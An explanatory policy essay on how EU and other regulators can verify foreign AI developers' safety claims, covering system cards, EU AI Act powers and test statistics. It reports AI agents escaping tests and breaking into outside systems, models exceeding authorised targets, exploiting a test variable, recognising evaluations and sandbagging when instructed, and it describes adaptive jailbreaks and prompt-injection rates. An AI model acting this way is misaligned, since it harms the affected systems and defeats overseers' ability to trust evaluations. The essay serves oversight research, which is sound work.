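# When Regulators Can Rely on a Foreign AI Developer's Safety Claims and When They Need the Underlying Evidence

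## Safety claims, the evidence beneath them, and the regulators who want to see it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and publish part of what they find, usually in a long document about the model called a system card or model card. Publishing one has become common practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The companies keep the test questions, the transcripts of what the model did, the logs of things that went wrong, and the model itself. This is awkward for a government in another country, which has to decide whether a product is safe enough for its public based on a document the seller wrote.

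The European Union is in this position with the American developers. Its AI Act puts extra safety duties on companies that build the most capable models, which the law calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

One case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On 3 September OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Earlier that year, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) recounts. With that incident in mind, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest problems in a benchmark where the model must break into software and bring back a hidden string, the "flag". It planted a second flag in a neighbouring service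 that was off limits, so that a model stuck on its assigned problem would have a forbidden way to score. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the result in one sentence: the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so in 0% of cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, also had access to Astra before release. It gave the model difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that catch hacking. Astra carried out full attacks on outside software projects in 29.2% of the simulations, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra therefore behaved worse than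 Sol on AISI's test, although it behaved much better on OpenAI's.

Both results can be right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer document behind the launch post, acknowledges that a zero on two planted services is limited evidence about anything else. UK AISI warned that Astra may have acted as it did because it recognized the simulation. The card also summarizes AISI's work, reporting that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples (about 12%). Those samples presumably came from a different set of runs than the 29.2% figure, which AISI published in its own account 25 days after release.

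### How a safety test produces records

Most of the numbers in a system card come from the same procedure. Evaluators write questions or tasks, decide whether the model's safeguards should be on or off, run the model, score its output by some rule and compare the score with a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests is small enough to describe in full.

The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific. They cover the stages of making a biological weapon and focus on knowledge that people gain only through lab work or from the right colleagues. OpenAI has, reasonably, never published the questions, because questions that circulate end up in training data and the test then measures memory. Running the model on the questions produces transcripts, which are by far the largest record. A full set contains every answer, the model's written reasoning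 (its "chain of thought") and the settings, such as the model version and reasoning effort.

Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 of 60 if it went through the set once. That is well below the 80% threshold, which is the consensus score of human experts. But Astra also refused many questions, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse in this area. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, since a model that won't help may still know how. Counting Astra's 16 refusals this way raises its score to 90.00%, or 54 of 60, which is above the threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions instead, which on this test would give 38 of 44, or 86%.

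Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI's rule is a choice between risking overrating an ability and risking missing it, and that nothing in the card distinguishes this choice from a technical matter. Readers can tell that OpenAI made the more cautious choice because it published both scores. To check it, a regulator would need the grading file, which shows exactly what counted as a refusal and whether some of the 16 were just bad answers.

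There is less documentation of how thresholds are set. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for three newer tests of biological design, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A regulator would need to see the survey responses to know whether the experts agreed with one another.

To find the worst a model can do, testers switch off its filters and, where they can, use a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. They need all the safeguards on when testing whether the product is safe for customers to use. The configuration file records these settings, and mistakes in it change results. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because it had misconfigured the original run, which nobody could have noticed from the original scores.

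### The layers of evidence

The published summary shows what the company concluded and sometimes why. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that it released the model anyway because it regards training, more than any monitor, as the main protection. This information is useful and free to regulators, but the company chooses what to include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely establishes the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

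The next layer down is the confidential model report. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting the AI Act's duties, must send one to the AI Office before release and update it as risks change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the report's contents, including risk analysis, mitigations, model behaviour and external evaluations. According to the Astra card, OpenAI tested its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It showed the scenarios to a few trusted outsiders but kept them out of the card because they might help a real attacker. Details such as the choice of pathogens seem to belong in the confidential report and nowhere more public. Companies must also decide what to disclose, and to whom, about models they use only in-house. *What Should Frontier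 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of such disclosure separately for capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance.

A model report is still the company's own prose. The test materials and transcripts are what the prose rests on. One of OpenAI's tests gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without letting on that only one in each set would. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out anyway, from a variable in the test environment whose name included the phrase "single_true". No score shows a thing like that. (OpenAI chose to print it in the card, and is retiring the test.)

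Whoever runs a test holds the transcripts, and that isn't always the developer. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cyber evaluation and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. Two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI learned of them from AISI nine days after the evaluation started.

Some evidence doesn't exist until someone runs the model. OpenAI had no record of the 29.2% figure before AISI wrote its scenarios and ran them. How much an outsider can learn this way depends on the depth of model access, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate matters, and too little of any one can let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. Apollo Research,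 a private evaluator, had three days with Astra. At one setting, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way.

The least public sources of evidence are the company's usage and incident logs, its internal messages and its employees. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that the AI Office had received the companies' incident reports but still had no overall view. It had asked the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. The count, if it exists, is in the companies' logs. ECO reports that Virkkunen also said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents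 are doing, so the logs may be incomplete too.

### Four kinds of claim

A regulator should look for different things in these layers depending on what the company has claimed. The Astra launch included four kinds of claim, the last of which is efficacy, meaning that the product does what its maker sells it to do.

| Claim about | Example from the Astra launch | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
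| Ability | Astra is below OpenAI's "Critical" danger level in biology | Tests with safeguards off, on a helpful-only version; transcripts that show the model really tried |
| Safeguards | Hidden instructions in web pages and files hijack Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol (8.5% against 27.0% over 15 attempts) | Attacks by skilled outsiders on the product as customers get it |
| The company's conduct | OpenAI monitors all tool-using work with Astra inside the company | Logs, governance records, interviews with staff |
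| Efficacy | Computer tasks take about 47% less time than with GPT-5.6 Sol | Trials on users' own tasks, in the shipped product |

The claim about the planted flag belongs with the claims about safeguards, because OpenAI treats the model's trained restraint as its first line of defence. Claims about the developer's conduct differ from the rest because testing the model cannot show whether staff read the alerts.

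Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are the hardest to support, because it is hard to show that something is absent. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, and concluded that it would probably not reliably catch the model if it tried this unprompted.

A company can use the same score to show how well its product works and how dangerous it is, and an error in the score affects the two claims differently. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The launch post presents this as a selling point, and the system card treats it as a sign of danger. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given and recalled a different, published one from memory. If so, the efficacy claim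 overstates the product, while the safety conclusion, that the model should be treated as dangerous, errs towards caution. When a company claims that a model can't do something, a score that is too low works in the company's favor.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a registry that gives every claim in a system card its own identifier and links it to the scoring rule, the conditions of testing and of use, and the available evidence. The paper warns that the registry won't correct the imbalance if the developer alone describes the conditions of use.

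### Why it matters that the developer is foreign

A regulator that doubts a domestic company's report can usually send an inspector. The AI Office cannot easily do this when a company's staff, premises and records are in the United States. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, but the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) found that this had little effect in the case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models spread as downloadable files. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models for hacking ability itself, so it doesn't have to rely on developers' own attestations.

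The developer must also follow its own country's law, which may protect documents that a foreign regulator wants, and export controls could limit the technical detail or model access it can give officials abroad. Its home government may also have an interest in what is disclosed, because it might want a national champion to do well overseas or not want anyone else to look closely at a model with military uses. A foreign regulator also cannot rely on approval in the developer's home country, as it might with a medicine. The American review of Astra before release was voluntary and expressly not a clearance, and Europe has no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

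Foreign governments may also learn about incidents late. After agents running on OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites, including a health statistics portal, the company did not share its findings until its investigation was complete. It apologised in September for not sharing preliminary findings sooner, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports.

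### Regulators and AI security institutes

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a regulator, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests that month. A company that answers with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

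AISI has none of these powers, and neither does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can test a model only if its developer agrees. The leading companies have favoured AISI for this reason, Euronews (2026) reports, and in return AISI has often seen models before anyone else in government, including Anthropic's Mythos while Brussels was still negotiating for access. The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer can stop giving access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI the later Mythos 5.1 before release.

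By contrast, the AI Office can compel the companies to answer, but they dispute whether its rules bind them before a model reaches the market. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

A regulator that has a developer's published summary can accept the safety claim, ask for the documents behind it, test the model, or place people inside the company. Each step is more burdensome for both sides than the one before. The AI Act roughly follows this order, allowing the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation when the documents are insufficient. Placing people inside companies is still mostly a proposal. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams in the leading laboratories, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to hosting third-party evaluators.

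## What the law lets a regulator demand from a foreign developer

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, paid or free, so a Californian developer comes under the Act the day it opens a new model to European customers.

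Developers have more obligations if their model carries systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add others to the category. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing far ahead, so the AI Office should hear about a model while it is still in training. The European Commission explains this in a Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

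Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before its model goes on sale. The AI Office can then write to the representative in addition to the developer or instead of it. The representative keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years and hands it over on request. Under Article 54(5), a representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. That would be a useful warning, but representatives know only what the developer shows them. The technical documentation only describes the model and its testing, while the transcripts and logs stay with the developer.

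### Documents

Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the documentation that the Act already requires developers to write. This documentation covers how they trained and tested the model and, for the most capable models, how they assessed and reduced systemic risk. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the developer complies.

The clause on additional information matters more for checking a safety claim, because the Commission can use it to request material that the developer never prepared for outsiders, such as the grading file for OpenAI's biology test or the survey answers behind a threshold. The Commission must tie each item it requests to a duty in the Act. That would be easy for the grading file, since the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, but harder for a general request for more information about Astra.

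A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines. Specifying the information is hard for a regulator that has read only the summary, because it has to know a record exists before it can name it. For this reason, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request, and ask how the company runs its tests. The scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons. The developer's lawyers may send the reply, but the developer stays responsible if it is incomplete or misleading.

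Articles 91 to 93 do not include the power to enter a company's premises, which Commission officials have in competition cases. The AI Office therefore depends mostly on the company's written replies to assess claims about its conduct, such as whether staff read the alerts from a monitoring system.

### Two routes to the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself for either of two reasons, after consulting the Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

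One reason is to check whether the developer complies with the Act. The AI Office can rely on this reason only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it must first have asked for documents and be able to explain what they don't establish. Suppose a developer reports that a model fell below its danger threshold in biology and supplies the scores and the grading file, but never tested a helpful-only version of the model. The AI Office could cite the missing test and run it.

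The other reason is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. For this, the AI Office needs no earlier request and no finding about the documents, though the model must be one with systemic risk. Under the Act, the AI Office may investigate "in particular following" a "qualified alert," a warning from the scientific panel that a model may pose a concrete risk across the Union. That wording leaves room to act without an alert, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats one as a condition for this kind of evaluation and describes the AI Office's powers as escalating in sequence.

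The difference matters most for evidence that doesn't exist until someone runs the model, such as Astra's 29.2% attack rate in UK AISI's simulations. On the compliance route, a regulator would have had to show that OpenAI's documents were insufficient before knowing what they lacked. On the systemic-risk route, it could have started from a concern about risk and run the model. Either way, it must give the developer its reasons, its legal basis and a deadline.

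### How deep the access goes

The Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model) and other technical means, including source code. The Commission spelled out the rest in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may ask for:

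- access through an API, or internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model.

Access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees ..." This is probably the most valuable phrase in the regulation, because developers' own staff use versions of a model that the public never sees. If OpenAI's safety researchers can run a helpful-only Astra with the filters off, the AI Office can ask to do the same, although the regulation doesn't mention helpful-only models. The AI Office can also ask to use any new tool that staff get for looking inside a model.

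Other provisions address ways a developer could formally comply while obstructing the evaluation. The Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, because a cyber evaluation that needs hundreds of long runs is impractical over a connection that allows ten a day. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. With logs, a developer could see which risks worried the regulator and prepare its answers. It could also copy the test questions, which would make them unreliable for testing later models. But without logs, the developer would find it harder to notice an intruder using the regulator's login.

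The regulation doesn't specify where the weights would be kept. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy in Brussels or a supervised session on the developer's servers, and developers will presumably push for the session. American export controls may also matter here.

### Measures and fines

If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to meet its documentation duties, put mitigation measures in place, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for mitigation measures only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It therefore can't require a developer to strengthen its hacking filters based only on an alarming system card from the developer or a bad result from UK AISI. It has to evaluate the model first.

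Oddly, restriction, withdrawal and recall carry no such condition, only the general one that a measure must be necessary and appropriate. A developer that faced a recall without an evaluation would surely challenge it in court. A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without having tested anything. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition cases, and warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office is unwilling to confront them.

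The Commission can request information, evaluations and measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. Under the implementing regulation, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must show urgency, based on a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding that the developer seems to have broken the Act. An incident report and a system card might be enough for that finding, so the Commission may be able to take its most drastic step in an emergency with the least evidence. But the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't provide for interim measures, so a developer might well argue that the Commission can't create such a power by implementing regulation.

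Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, ignoring a measure the Commission requested, withholding access to the model, or answering a request incorrectly or not at all. Christoph gives a lower cap for refusals (1% or €7.5 million), but Article 101 sets the same cap for all of these. A lower cap for refusals would give a company with damaging evidence a reason to withhold it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

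Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give it access to the file. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the file without redactions. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or raise the fine. Delay doesn't help the developer much, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for documents or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on misleading information, so a decision to accept a developer's claim is not final if the claim turns out to be false.

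### What the Code adds

The Act requires developers to publish only one document, a summary of the content they used for training. They report on safety to the AI Office largely through the Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

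Signatories must explain in the model report why they judged the risk acceptable. They must also describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months. Companies would rarely publish such plans in a system card. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sees the last two requirements as signs that the Code's drafters had internal use in mind.

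The Code also commits signatories to providing some underlying evidence, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office requests them. Five transcripts are too few to check a rate. If a model misbehaved in 12% of runs, roughly as Astra did in AISI's samples, five random transcripts would show no misbehaviour about half the time (0.88 to the fifth power is 0.53). They are more useful for seeing how the test worked, such as whether the model was really trying or what the grader accepted as a refusal.

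Signatories publish a summarised version of the report, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. They send the AI Office the full report, except for anything national security law requires them to redact. For an American developer, that means American law, so the AI Office could receive a report with gaps in the parts on hacking or weapons.

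According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines also promise more trust to developers that sign the Code, while other developers should expect more requests for information and more detailed ones. This is a limited form of reliance. While the Code was in draft, the Commission explained that following it would be a way to demonstrate compliance but would not create a presumption of conformity.

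### Models still in testing

The AI Office can use these powers only if the Act covers the model. The incidents that alarmed Brussels in 2026 happened during developers' tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

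Lawyers who doubt that the EU AI Act applies start from Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes tests on products a company means to sell. These lawyers argue that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, so there is nothing to enforce. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation and that experts have not settled how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model is released.

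The Commission's two statements on when the Act applies don't quite match. In September it told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. In October a Commission official accepted that it would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports the remark and adds that such a broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes.

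The September argument is strong for models that a developer intends to sell. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from the *development* of a model with systemic risk, and the duty to notify the Commission about training compute can arise before training ends. In its questions and answers, the Commission treats these duties as applying during development when the company intends to sell the model. If that is right, the AI Office could ask OpenAI, once Astra was on sale, for records of tests the company had run months earlier.

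The October argument is weaker. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to somebody in the course of business, and a model that breaks out of a test isn't being supplied to anyone. Hugging Face is also an American platform, so the Commission would have to show what the effect in Europe was. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* mentions another possible legal basis, that the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which sounds like a planned field trial rather than an unplanned breakout.

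Models that a company never releases are an even harder case. By OpenAI's own account, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Andrš argues that companies can't assume that models they keep in-house are outside the law's scope.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, sorts these cases by how the model is used. The Act arguably does not cover research and testing before a company starts using a model internally, or a model that serves only scientific research. It arguably does cover a model that the company puts to work, say in its legal or personnel department, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union." The phrase "in the Union" is a problem when the developer is foreign, because staff in San Francisco are outside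 the Union, though staff in a Dublin office would be inside it. The Commission's questions and answers offer some further support for covering internal use. According to them, a company that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market too, and the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

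In the meantime, the Commission can often avoid the problem by choosing what to ask. Its first requests, in August, concerned security, external testing and monitoring after release, which are all obligations OpenAI and Anthropic already have for models on sale. It has also treated at least one test incident as reportable. Soares writes that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. If a developer refused to answer questions about an unreleased model, the Commission would have to fine it, and the Court of Justice could then decide whether the Act applied.

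### What other governments can get

No other government in the table below can both compel a foreign developer to hand over this much and ask for the weights. "Summary" means the government gets roughly what the public gets plus incident reports, "documents" means it can demand the company's records, and "model" means it can run the system itself.

| Regime | Start | What the government gets | Depth |
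|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Documents on request; access up to weights and employee level | Model, by law |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework and release reports; incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Summary |
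| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year | Results of safety work on the largest models; records and on-site inspection if the ministry suspects a breach | Documents |
| China, generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services that could sway opinion; explanations of training data and algorithms on inspection | Documents, and the running service |
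| UK | No statute; testing since 2023 | Whatever the developer agrees to, often the model before release | Model, by consent |
| US federal agreements | August 2024 | Access to major models before and after release, for companies that sign | Model, by consent |

South Korea, like the EU, makes large foreign companies appoint a local agent. China can block a foreign service that breaks its rules. Neither measure gives a regulator much power over a developer that stays out of the country, and the leading American models are not officially available in China anyway.

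California's SB 53 gives regulators less access to evidence than the EU's AI Act does, but it covers internal use more clearly. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes, whereas the AI Act never expressly mentions internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of those assessments, normally every three months, but has no power to test the models. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

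The British and American institutes, by contrast, have access to the model but no legal right to it. The Commission couldn't compel access before August 2026 either. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered a different model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos.

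Three major proposals before members of the US Congress in early December 2026 would create a federal regulator able to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

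## What a published safety report can show by itself

A regulator usually learns which records to ask a developer for by reading the system card. Some weaknesses in the developer's safety claims are visible in the card itself. For example, if a developer concludes that a model is safe because it passed a test it was almost certain to pass, a careful reader can notice this without seeing any transcripts.

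### Six questions for a system card

STREAM is the most detailed standard for these documents and covers tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the developer built and graded the test, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability ("elicitation"), the scores, the human or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation. Most of the criteria apply equally well to tests of hacking or deception.

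Six questions cover the main points. A regulator should ask them about each test that supports a safety claim, because developers often describe one test well and another badly.

1. Which version of the model did the developer test? Developers test interim versions during training, and the released model may behave differently. They also sometimes carry a result over from an earlier model because the new one is similar, which needs its own evidence.
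2. Which safeguards were on? Look for a helpful-only version if the claim is about ability, and for the full product if the claim is about safeguards.
3. How many attempts did the model get, and is the score an average or the best of them? Without the number of attempts, a percentage has no margin of error.
4. Who scored the answers? If another AI model did the grading, the developer should report how often it agreed with human graders.
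5. What result would have changed the developer's decision, and did the developer fix it in advance? A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can always pass.
6. What is missing? Compare the card with the developer's previous one and with rivals' cards on the same test. If a test has disappeared, changed its question format or lost its human baseline, the developer should explain why.

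An unanswered question doesn't make the claim false. It gives the regulator something specific to request.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard, which they had helped write, to three system cards from spring 2025. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, settled disagreements with the third, and sent the results to the companies for comment. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

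The companies could improve a lot by copying one another, since for 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one card partly met the standard. No card met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. These gaps correspond to questions 2 and 5 above and matter most when a developer claims that a model can't do something.

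Two of the examples show how much an omission can hide. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, although on one of these the experts had taken a harder version.

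STREAM grades the reporting of a test rather than its quality, so a bad test could still get a high grade if the developer describes it well. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show any details too dangerous to publish to a third party, such as an AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the model card. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make judgement calls. Each developer would have to record its decision at each point, and regulators could then spot a lab that consistently decides differently from the others.

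*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a list of every safety claim in a paper and the material needed to check it. It cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which the industry averaged 40 out of 100. Under the proposal's three tiers, authors would publish the material or, if that is dangerous, show it to confidential reviewers. If they could do neither, they could still mention the claim but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

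A conference can't impose this rule on system cards, because companies publish those themselves. But a regulator could adopt it for the third tier and apply it more strictly. The AI Office has the legal power to read confidential material, so a developer dealing with it has few excuses for making a claim that nobody outside the company can check.

### What zero failures proves

Developers like to report that a model failed zero times, and the strength of this result depends almost entirely on the number of attempts. Suppose the model's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent. The chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p) to the power n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

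(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Fifty clean attempts support a claim of "below 6%", and 300 support "below 1%". A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean attempts. OpenAI's 0% for Astra on the planted flag should be read alongside the number of runs.

Even a failure rate "below 1%" allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Tighter bounds are practical to establish for short questions but not for long tasks. In the runs where Claude models broke into real companies' systems, described below, the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Thirty thousand runs of ten hours would take 34 years of machine time. Developers can run them in parallel, but they are unlikely to do so for every risk they test.

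The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. Repeated runs of one task don't meet this assumption very well, because they share that task's peculiarities. A hundred runs on each of three tasks provide strong evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about a fourth. The sample is also unrepresentative if the model recognises a test and behaves better in it.

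The assumption fails completely when attackers adapt. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards sees which requests the model refuses, changes the wording, keeps what gets furthest and tries again, so each attempt depends on the ones before instead of being drawn at random from the developer's test set. Once an attack works, they can share it, and thousands of people can repeat it. A test of 300 fixed prompts with no failures bounds the failure rate for similar prompts, but not for a prompt that a skilled attacker writes after studying all 300.

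OpenAI reports that hidden instructions hijacked Astra 8.5% of the time over 15 attempts. If this is the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds, and if the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed about 45% of the time. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts might do much better. But if Astra is immune in most of the scenarios, more attempts without such learning would add little. For claims about safeguards, a card should report who the attackers were, how long they had and whether they could see the filters respond.

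### What outsiders and logs have added

Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its evidence than most developers have, so many of the best-documented corrections concern its reports. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

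METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained the questions and some details of the follow-up. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had first answered differently. Anthropic followed up with only those five and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. A reader could have learned about the five from the Opus 4.6 system card, but METR learned about the missing answer only in private correspondence.

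The survey couldn't have shown much anyway. Its lowest option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% counted as a no. By the same arithmetic as before, with all 15 respondents answering no, up to 18% of the wider staff could still believe the answer is yes.

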